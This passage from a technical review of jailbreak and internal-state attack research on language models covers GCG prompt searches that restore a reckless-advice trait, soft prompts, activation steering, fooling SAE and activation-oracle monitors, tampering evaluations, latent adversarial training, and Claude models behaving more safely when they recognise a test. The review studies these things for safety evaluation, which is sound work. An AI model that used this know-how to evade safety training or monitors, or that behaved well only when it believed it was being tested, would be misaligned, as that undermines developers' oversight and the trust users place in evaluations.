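Most of this separation came from the fine-tuning. In the original models, the same token vectors gave an isolation of only 3.5 on Qwen, 0.8 on Gemma and 1.3 on OLMo.

Results from a control token suggest that a state close to the label's can be enough to bring the trait back. The token kept the embedding of the word "thing" and skipped the first stage of training. After fine-tuning, its state was close to that of the typed word. On Qwen, typing "thing" raised the danger of the model's sports advice by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the token itself raised it by 0.52.

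### The trait returns by another route

In the gradient search that brought the trait back on Gemma and OLMo, Africa and Holmes ran GCG over system prompts of 20 tokens, without an internal target. For a system prompt $s$, it maximised

$$\sum_{(x,\, y^+,\, y^-)} \big[\log p(y^+ \mid s, x) - \log p(y^- \mid s, x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a request, $y^+$ the first 48 tokens of a reckless answer and $y^-$ those of its safe rewrite. Each of the 250 steps used four such pairs and tested 64 token swaps. The search allowed only ordinary keyboard characters and rejected any prompt whose tokens would change when someone typed it.

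They ran the search on three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned with the English description as its label, and one fine-tuned with the invented token instead. Each version then answered each of 50 requests four times under each of the three resulting prompts. The table gives the highest share of answers that a language model judged to be both dangerous and believable.

| Model and task | Original | English label | Invented token |
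|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

On Gemma, the prompts found using the English-label version also brought the trait back in the version with the invented token, in 44% of sports answers and 41% of finance answers. An attacker therefore doesn't need the weights of the exact model they want to attack.

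The evidence for Qwen's resistance is stronger on finance than on sports. On sports, the search barely worked even against the version with an English label, so its failure against the invented token may reflect a weak search. On finance, the same method reached 69% against the English label and 5.5% against the invented token.

The comparison also depends on the measure. When answers were judged only on danger, the original Gemma scored 0.94 out of 1 on sports under its worst prompt, compared with 0.75 for the version with the token. Africa and Holmes also required answers to be believable because the original models' dangerous answers were often absurd, but they chose this measure after seeing the results of the search. On 240 answers from a related test, a second judge rated the original models' answers believable more often than the first judge did, and the token versions' answers less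 often. The true gap between the original and fine-tuned models may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

All 18 prompts asked in some way for wrong or misleading advice, with the request scattered among unreadable tokens. None came closer to the token's state than the nearest typed prompt, and none moved the activation further along the token's direction than the strongest typed prompts. So the trait did not require the token's state. The fine-tuned models could still write reckless advice, and a forceful enough request made Gemma and OLMo do so.

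On Gemma, however, the sports prompt found against the token version moved the activation 84% of the way along the token's direction, even though the complete vector was still far from the token's state. The prompt and the token may therefore have something in common that the distance between complete vectors doesn't reveal. Africa and Holmes also found that models which gave more dangerous advice without any label tended to start their answers further along a "recklessness" direction taken from the original model. A projection like this may be closer to a necessary condition than the full state is, but the evidence is a correlation across only six training methods.

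Isolation also didn't predict on which model the search would fail. OLMo's token was the most isolated in every run, yet the search partly restored the trait on OLMo and didn't restore it on Qwen. The comparison is rough because the files for the first trained token were lost, so the search used a second one, and because there was only one fine-tuning run per model and task. It also doesn't show that inputs can't produce the token's state, because the search was rewarded only for reckless answers, not for getting closer to that state. A search that targeted the token's state would test whether inputs can produce it.

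The trait can also appear without any attack. In a task designed to teach models to agree with a user's wrong answers, the token's state was well separated from those of typed prompts on both Qwen and OLMo. But under system prompts that didn't ask for agreement, Qwen agreed with 27% of the wrong answers and OLMo with 18%. Fine-tuning had apparently tied only part of the behaviour to the token.

### Do different jailbreaks share an internal route?

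If all jailbreaks changed the same part of a model's internal state, a search would need only one target and a defender would need to monitor only one thing. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) present evidence that jailbreaks work through a largely shared mechanism. They used 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests for a particular format and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked often enough, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the difference between the mean activations for the same requests with and without the jailbreak, taken at the last token in a middle layer.

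In four models with weak safety training, the vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. A vector for happiness and a vector for translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. The similarity among jailbreaks is therefore not just a result of rewording the request or of activations generally pointing the same way.

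Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted jailbreak vectors, from the same type of jailbreak and from other types, from the model's activations as it ran. This reduced the average success rate from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%, depending on the model. Subtracting random vectors of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in plain English.

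This is good evidence that the vectors share something that affects refusal, but not that all the jailbreaks work the same way. In three of the four models, the vectors pointed partly away from the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so subtracting one makes the model represent a request as more harmful. That could restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak had avoided it. On Qwen, where subtraction stopped nearly every jailbreak, it also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

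Ball and colleagues tested the role of harmfulness by removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them. Average jailbreak success rates rose to 48% on Vicuna 13B, 40% on Vicuna 7B, 30% on Qwen and 7% on MPT. Making the request look less harmful therefore seems to be an important part of the jailbreaks' shared effect on the first three models, but subtracting what remained of the vectors still worked better than subtracting random vectors. Jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness more were also not consistently more successful. On Qwen, a jailbreak called "evil confidant" changed apparent harmfulness comparatively little but succeeded about 96% of the time.

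Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 requests without an attack (35 × 300 is only 10,500). For each of five open models, they trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could also detect nonlinear patterns.

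Probes using all layers were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when tested on the kinds of attacks they had been trained on. Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. The probes transferred better only for a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct, nonlinear features.

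A probe's poor transfer between attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem that the attacks work through different mechanisms. Success rates differed greatly between attacks. On the Mistral model, half of the methods succeeded at most 26% of the time, while one succeeded over 90% of the time. A probe could therefore predict most outcomes just by recognising which attack was used. It could then fail on an attack it had never seen, even if the attacks shared a mechanism.

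Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations. Pushing activations towards predicted attack success nearly doubled the rate of harmful compliance, and nonlinear probes had larger effects than linear ones. So the probes detected something that influences behaviour, even if they also detected particular attacks.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compare a request with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compare jailbreak attempts that succeed with attempts that fail. If nearly every jailbreak makes a request look less harmful, but whether the model complies depends on details of the attack, the jailbreak vectors would resemble one another and the probes would still transfer poorly. Both results could therefore be correct if jailbreaks share a component that often contributes to success but isn't sufficient for it. The models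 in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may differ.

### Readouts that change while the behaviour stays the same

The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* reports a small experiment with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the examined model, Gemma 2 9B. The experimenter used gradient descent to find a vector $v$ that made the oracle answer "Bird" with over 99% probability when asked what group of animals the model was thinking about. When the experimenter added this vector to Gemma's activations at layer 21 and asked it to list five animals, it listed five birds.

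The second search looked for a vector with the same effect on the oracle but as little effect as possible on Gemma. It minimised

$$\max(0,\, L_{\text{oracle}} - 0.01) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert h^{\text{steered}}(p_i) - h(p_i) \big\rVert^2 + 5\big(\lVert v \rVert_2 - 1\big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{oracle}}$ is the negative log-probability of "Bird" and $h(p_i)$ is the final-layer activation for a neutral prompt $p_i$. The new vector changed the final layer by only 1.5 on this squared measure, compared with 52 for the first. The oracle still answered "Bird", but Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Without any steering, its list had included a penguin.

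The pattern appeared in all three attempts with birds, but was reliable for no other concept. The result may also depend on how the oracle receives a vector. The experimenter inserted the vector at the oracle's first layer, but added it to Gemma's activations at layer 21, where it might have a different effect. The vector could therefore have made the oracle say "Bird" without representing birds at layer 21, which would still be a failure of the readout. Because the experimenter added the vector directly, the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same mismatch.

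Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a similar mismatch using real text. They adapted GCG to change one token in a prompt so that the prompt's SAE latents would either differ from those of the original or resemble those of an unrelated text. They measured similarity as the share of the most active latents that two texts had in common.

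In Gemma2-9B, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original prompt to between 20% and 30%. Searching for a match to an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The search could also switch off about 90% of the individual latents chosen for that test. It consistently failed only at activating the latents that were least active on the original prompt, probably because many of them never activate on any text.

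Li and colleagues argue that the model's activations barely changed. They trained linear probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a request is harmful or a film review is positive, and applied them to the altered prompts. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets, and by 0 to 2.3 points for harmful requests.

An SAE can exaggerate small changes because a latent is active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1.00 and the underlying value falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the latent switches off even though the activation has barely changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the search also switched off some of the most active latents. A probe that still classifies a request as harmful shows only that one property has survived, and the rest of the activation may have changed. The evidence about behaviour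 is even weaker, because Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on refusal. They read some of the model's own summaries of the altered prompts and found that these rarely reflected the new token.

Much of the instability in the set of active latents occurred without an attack. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original set fell to between 66% and 73%, although none of the individual latents under test switched on or off. A change in the set of active latents is therefore weak evidence that the meaning has changed. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model can still behave harmfully when a monitor classifies its activations as benign.

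### Similar outputs from different internal states

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied pairs of prompts with similar effects on the output. For a natural prompt $p^*$, they sampled continuations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the model and used GCG to find another prompt $p$ that made the same continuations likely. The objective was to minimise

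$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big],$$

an estimate of the divergence between the two output distributions. They did this with 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and with a small model trained on children's stories.

They then trained probes on the activation at the last token to tell the optimised prompts from the natural ones. Each probe used only the activation entries whose averages differed most between the two groups, and a few entries were enough for high accuracy. The same method did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts or, more surprisingly, from randomly generated ones.

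The probe may partly be detecting unusual last tokens, since optimised prompts use rarer tokens than natural ones. The outputs were also only approximately the same. Melamed and colleagues kept pairs with a divergence of up to 10. At a divergence of 10, the natural prompt's continuations are typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times less likely under the optimised prompt. Averaged over 50 tokens, the difference is a modest 0.2 in log-probability per token, but it could account for some of the difference in activations.

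Melamed and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare the next-token predictions for each pair at every layer. In the instruction-tuned models, the two sets of predictions were similar in the early layers, moved apart in the middle and came back together in the last few layers. If this reflects the model's actual computation, a particular middle-layer state isn't necessary for a given output. A search that targets a middle layer could therefore miss prompts that would produce the desired behaviour through a different state.

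Melamed and colleagues also set the entries that best identified optimised prompts to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Zeroing these entries changed the tokens more than zeroing random ones, so the selected entries did affect the output. But at most layers, zeroing them disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimised ones, so there was little sign that optimised prompts depended on them more.

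## What does a successful search show about the robustness of safety training?

Papers usually report an attack success rate both when a user's prompt gets a model to explain how to commit a crime and when a researcher gets the same explanation by editing the model's activations. Both results show that safety training has failed, but only the first shows that it has failed in ordinary use, because most users can't edit activations.

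### What success proves at each level of access

Only someone who runs the model can edit its activations. That includes the developer and anyone who has downloaded open weights or stolen closed ones. If an edit produces a harmful and accurate answer, safety training has left the relevant knowledge in the model and only suppressed its use. This is already a practical risk for open-weight models, because their users can make the same edit. It is still unknown whether any text would have the same effect on a model behind a chat window.

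Soft prompts usually require the same access, since a chat service creates embeddings only from real tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) points out some exceptions. Some retrieval systems pass documents to the model as vectors instead of tokens, so whoever controls the retrieval can choose those vectors. Some multimodal models take in images the same way, although a person who uploads an image controls the vectors only indirectly, through the pixels. A successful soft prompt shows that the model's unmodified layers will produce the behaviour for some input, but there may be no text close to that input.

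A discrete prompt that works is direct proof of a weakness that users can exploit. A failed search is much weaker evidence of robustness, because another search might have found a prompt that works.

These levels are partly nested. Every discrete prompt is also a soft prompt, so if no soft prompt of 20 vectors could produce the behaviour, no text of 20 tokens could either. But a search rarely finds the best soft prompt, so a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness to text. Even if no vector used for ordinary steering could produce the behaviour, a prompt still might, because adding one vector at every position can't reproduce the effect of most prompts.

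### How much output can one vector control?

Fort measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate by freely choosing a given number of vectors. In his detailed experiments he changed only the embedding layer's output vectors, so what he describes as an attack on activations amounts to a soft prompt at the start of the context.

For each run, he drew a context of random tokens and a target of $t$ random tokens. He then used 300 steps of gradient descent to adjust the vectors of the first $a$ tokens until the target became the most likely continuation. He scored each run by the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly and defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which this share falls to one half. The results fit a straight line,

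$$t_{\max} = \kappa a,$$

where $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that each attacked token controls. In Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was 124 with one attacked token, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight.

The law extends to weaker attackers. If the attacker can change only a fraction $f$ of each vector's entries, and the same change has to work in $n$ contexts with different targets, it becomes

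$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n}.$$

With one attacked token and eight contexts, $t_{\max}$ in Pythia-1.4B was 17, close to an eighth of 124.

Fort explains the law by counting bits. A vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each gives the attacker $dp$ bits to set, and choosing one output token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. The attack resistance is the number of input bits needed to control one bit of output:

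$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}.$$

In Pythia-70M, a vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 output tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or about 378 bits. The resistance is the ratio of the two, about 21.7.

| Model | Entries per vector ($d$) | Attack multiplier ($\kappa$) | Attack resistance ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
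| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort calls the resistance remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25 across model sizes and families. That describes the Pythia models fairly well, but Phi-1 needs twice as many bits as the upper end of this range. The theory also predicts that wider models should be easier to control, yet the multiplier is lower for Pythia-2.8B than for the narrower Pythia-1.4B. (For Pythia-1.4B, Fort's text gives a multiplier of 119 instead of the 128.4 in his table.)

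To compare soft prompts with text, Fort replaced the first tokens of a 40-token context in Pythia-70M, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. The attack needed about 12 tokens to force one chosen output token and 33 to force four, an average multiplier of about 0.12. A free vector therefore controlled about 200 times as much output as a real token did. Counting bits predicts an even larger gap, about 500 times, because a token carries far fewer bits than a vector. Per bit, tokens controlled the output more efficiently, with a resistance of 8.3. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

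The token figure probably underestimates what text can do, because searching one position at a time can miss combinations that work. Random targets are also unusually hard to produce. If GCG's target strings had been random, its high rate of exact matches on Vicuna-7B would have been very unlikely at 0.12 output tokens per input token.

None of Fort's models had been through safety training, so his law doesn't measure how well such training holds up. Its main lesson is that a successful search may reveal little about what the model knows or is inclined to do, because an optimiser that can set thousands of numbers could write the answer into the vector itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, cite Fort's earlier work as an example of this problem. They avoid it by optimising each attack to work on many questions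 at once, so that it can't contain the answer to any particular one. The refusal direction can't contain a particular answer either, because it comes from averages over many requests.

### Soft prompts against safety-trained models

In early 2024, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used soft prompts to get harmful answers from open models with about 7 billion parameters. They placed 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after a harmful request and updated them with

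$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_e L),$$

where $L$ is low when the model is likely to begin with a chosen affirmative sentence. The sign function moves every entry by the same small amount, which they found more stable than ordinary gradient descent.

On Llama-2-7B, one soft prompt was trained on 130 requests and tested on the remaining three quarters of the set. After 30 steps, it made the model comply as often as a version fine-tuned for 50 steps to remove its safety training, which complied with 88.8% of requests. After 90 steps, the soft prompt reached 93.6%. When a separate soft prompt was optimised for each request, the model gave the affirmative opening after nine steps on average.

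Schwinn and colleagues report 100% success on Llama-2 with 20 vectors per request, but they counted a request as a success if any of the roughly 20 outputs they checked during the optimisation worked. When they counted only the output at the first step that produced the affirmative opening, the rate was 68.5%. They judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. They also generated the replies after the affirmative opening, and supplying an opening can be enough to get a model to comply. A separate toxicity classifier rated Llama-2's replies as significantly more toxic under attack, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on phrase matching. The classifier found no significant difference for Vicuna.

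Of the results for the four models, those for Llama-2 are the most relevant to safety training. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model with no safety training, and LlamaGuard-7B is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

In a second experiment, Schwinn and colleagues tested whether a version of Llama-2 still knew about the Harry Potter books after other researchers had trained it to forget them. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one answered 3.6%. With soft prompts, the altered model gave the correct answer at least once in 100 attempts for up to 30.9% of the questions. The soft prompts were optimised to make the model begin its reply with words that did not contain the answer, so at least some of the knowledge must have remained in the model.

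However, the model also answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once in 100 varied replies to the plain question. A user can do that without access to the model's internals, provided the service allows enough randomness. So the soft prompts revealed little more than repeated questioning did, though they were more reliable on any single attempt.

Later results with soft prompts vary more. Akar's soft suffixes nearly always produced German answers, but Mishra and colleagues' soft prefixes failed to reproduce a steered model's answers.

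### Steering and a text attack on the same models

Mishra and colleagues support their warning against treating successful steering as proof of a prompt weakness with an experiment on a simple text attack.

They forced a model's reply to begin with "Here", which makes a continuation such as "Here is an example" more likely than a refusal. They compared this with steering away from refusal, using 572 harmful requests and seven models. One of the models was a Llama-3-8B that other researchers had put through latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well despite perturbations to its activations. The table gives the share of replies without a refusal phrase.

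| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The two Llama-3-8B models respond to steering in nearly the same way, but the text attack works on only one of them. A model can therefore be easy to steer without being vulnerable to this text attack. The attack failed in all 572 attempts on the resistant model, so its true success rate for similar requests is probably below about 0.5%.

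It is much weaker evidence that text can't break the adversarially trained model. The "Here" attack uses one fixed word, with no search, while the steering vector comes from the model being attacked. Part of the gap between 0% and 91% may therefore come from the difference in attack strength. An optimised suffix or a long conversation might succeed where "Here" fails.

Forcing the first word also requires more access than an ordinary chat user has. Mishra and colleagues call the attack black-box because it needs no weights or activations, but the attacker must be able to write the start of the reply. The high rates for the other six models don't show that typing "Here" at the end of a message would have worked.

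Phrase matching probably also inflates the numbers. Llama-3.1-8B appears to comply with 39.7% of harmful requests without any attack. In Akar's test, many replies without refusal phrases were not harmful even under direct steering, so some of the replies behind the adversarially trained model's 91% may be harmless or incoherent.

The steering column is also a weak measure of robustness because every model scored between 91% and 100%. Those scores barely distinguish the model that resisted the text attack from those that didn't.

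### Can tampering predict attacks that nobody has tried?

Che and colleagues start from the problem that testers can try only a small share of all possible prompts, so the worst behaviour found is a lower bound on the worst that exists. Engineers handle a similar uncertainty by testing a building under heavier loads than it should ever carry. Che and colleagues propose doing the same with models by altering their activations or weights, which they call tampering, and using the result as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might elicit.

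They tested this mainly on unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they applied eight methods for removing knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight versions from each training run. They also included one public model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

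Five of their attacks used only text: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a prompt written by hand, and a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt. Six tampered with the model. Two of these optimised perturbations to the embeddings or to the activations at layer 5, and one deleted 15% of the weights. The other three briefly fine-tuned the model, either on unrelated text or on material chosen to restore the knowledge.

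The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Without attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
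| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered most of the lost knowledge in the first three altered models. It recovered less in the fourth, but that model had become so poor at writing that its resistance has little practical value. The fine-tuning probably didn't just teach the models the missing facts, because for six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples of harmless biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

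For each model, Che and colleagues then compared the stronger of two types of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran an attack that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

Models that were more vulnerable to attacks on embeddings and activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the text attacks, though the embedding and activation attacks didn't provide the cautious estimate. The same was true of deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Only the effects of these last two still correlated clearly with the success of the institute's private attack. Perhaps mild interventions predict better because they affect models to different degrees, while a strong one breaks nearly all of them.

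Tampering attacks also helped somewhat to predict how well text attacks would work. Che and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the highest success rate of any text attack on a language model from the success rates of a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions of the average success rate of text attacks.

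The evidence on refusal is more limited. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the five text attacks on eight of them. The exception was a model whose developer had trained it to comply with everything. With only nine models, they found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well the five text attacks worked.

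Che and colleagues also tried Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads its text over several turns of a conversation. The cautious estimate often failed for this attack, because the tampering attacks' success rates correlated with Cascade's but didn't tend to exceed it. They attribute this to their own attacks using only a single turn. But an evaluator guarding against unknown attacks can't assume that those attacks will use only one turn.

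The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because the text attacks were limited. Che and colleagues ran GCG for 10 to 50 steps, compared with 500 in the original experiments by Zou and colleagues, and a longer search might have exceeded the fine-tuning result on more models. The 65 models also aren't independent, because most are successive versions from the same few training runs.

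### How far both positions can be right

Mishra and colleagues deny that a successful edit shows that a successful prompt exists. Che and colleagues claim that tampering usually does at least as well as text, and so gives a cautious estimate of the risk. These claims are compatible, because a cautious estimate can be far too high. With Representation Rerouting, the best tampering attack raised accuracy by 40 percentage points and the best text attack by 2. A developer who treated the 40-point figure as a forecast of what users could do would probably overstate the risk, but relying on the 2-point figure would mean assuming that nobody will find a better prompt. Mishra and colleagues describe their result as tangential to that of Che and colleagues.

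The two papers also study different interventions. Mishra and colleagues discuss steering, while Che and colleagues base their cautious estimate on fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Every prompt has a counterpart among soft prompts, but a few steps of fine-tuning are not guaranteed to do at least as well as the best prompt. That relationship is empirical, and the data contain exceptions to it.

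The two groups disagree about what a tester should conclude when an attack on a closed model's internals succeeds. Mishra and colleagues want evaluations to report the result separately and not count it as a risk from users. Che and colleagues treat it as some evidence about undiscovered prompts. The correlations support a modest version of Che and colleagues' view for unlearned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. For refusal, a working text attack is still the best direct evidence.

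The adversarially trained Llama-3-8B could help settle this. Che and colleagues included what is probably the same model among their nine, and report that all the safety-tuned models were vulnerable, particularly to fine-tuning and Cascade. If Cascade worked well on this model, the 0% under the "Here" attack reflected the weakness of that attack, and the steering result was a correct sign of a problem.

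### What carries over to large deployed models

These experiments used small models. Fort tested models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Schwinn, Mishra, Che and their respective colleagues tested none with more than about 8 billion. But Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models with up to 72 billion parameters by editing one direction, so the vulnerability to internal edits isn't limited to very small models. There is less evidence on how well gradient searches for prompts work at that size, where they take a lot of compute.

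The existence of a prompt matters less when the weights are open, because anyone who has them can steer or fine-tune the model directly. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, this took far less computation than a search. Their fine-tuning attacks mostly used between 1 and 16 updates, while the GCG search needed at least 5,120 runs of the model. They note that tampering also directly threatens closed models if the weights leak or the developer lets customers fine-tune the models.

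An attacker without access to a closed model's weights could search on an open model and try the resulting prompt on the closed one. Schwinn and colleagues cite the original GCG work as evidence that prompts can transfer from small open models to large closed ones. Results on open models suggest that transfer depends heavily on how closely the models are related. Africa and Holmes's prompts transferred between two versions of Gemma, but Thompson and Sklar's universal prompt and the suffixes of Winninger and colleagues rarely worked on models not used in the search.

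Targeting an internal state may further limit how well a suffix transfers to other models. A refusal direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only in the model it came from, and a suffix that exploits details of that model may have no effect on others. However, Baldelli and colleagues showed in their feedback experiments that some effects of text on activations carry over between models.

A deployed product can also have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company offers in two forms. Fable, the public form, has additional safeguards, including classifiers that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users of Mythos face fewer restrictions. A prompt that gets the underlying model to comply could therefore work in one product and fail in the other. Anthropic's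 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the additional production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The company also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, but this is again a lower bound, because it depends on which attacks the testers tried.

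Developers have full access to their own models, so they can also use steering to check whether a model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising the test. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When testers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, and one steering vector led to misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. Mishra and colleagues cite the system card for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figure is uncertain.

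Such a result suggests that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is, but the 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The steered activations differ from any that a real conversation produces, and steering with a vector can change more than the property it is labeled with. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic in which steering a feature associated with one social bias substantially changed another bias. Comparing the result with steering along random vectors of the same length would help separate the effect of lower awareness from that of general disruption.

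Evaluation awareness has remained a concern in newer models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that translates activations into text and used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

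Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge score them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, reports these figures and criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

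Testers could get part of that estimate from steering, by running the same audits with the awareness suppressed and comparing the model's choices. They could then search for prompts that a user could realistically send and that also lower the awareness, and check whether the model makes the same choices.

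## Does training against internal perturbations protect a model from adversarial prompts?

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, train the model to behave well on those inputs, and repeat. This only helps with failures the search can find, and some may be impossible to find before deployment. The standard example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Even a developer who knew about this trigger couldn't write an input that contains it, but someone might publish the factors while the model is in use.

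Relaxed adversarial training, an idea from 2019, drops the requirement to produce the actual input. The search may instead return a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the developer trains the model against what it would do in that case. Some descriptions are unfair tests. No model could pass "an input that makes the model harm people", for instance. One version of the idea therefore weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true in use, and estimates the risk as

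$$P(\alpha) \cdot P(\text{harm} \mid \alpha).$$

If a situation has a one-in-a-million chance of arising and the model would do harm in half of such cases, the estimated risk is one in two million.

The forum post *Latent Adversarial Training* applies this idea to activations, with a search program as the adversary that changes them directly. In the RSA-2048 example, the program only has to find and change the value that records whether the model has seen the factors, which it can do without having the factors themselves.

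The drawback of changing activations directly is that it gives no estimate of $P(\alpha)$. Altered activations are almost always states that no prompt produces exactly, and some are far from any state a prompt could produce. Training a model to behave well in those states may use up capacity or change its ordinary behaviour without blocking any adversarial prompts.

### One step of latent adversarial training

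Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed latent adversarial training (LAT) for neural networks in two papers in 2024, and later papers on jailbreak defences often use it for comparison. One of these, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), gives a detailed recipe. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$. Write $f_\theta$ for the part of the model that computes the activations up to a chosen layer, and $g_\theta$ for the rest. The objective is

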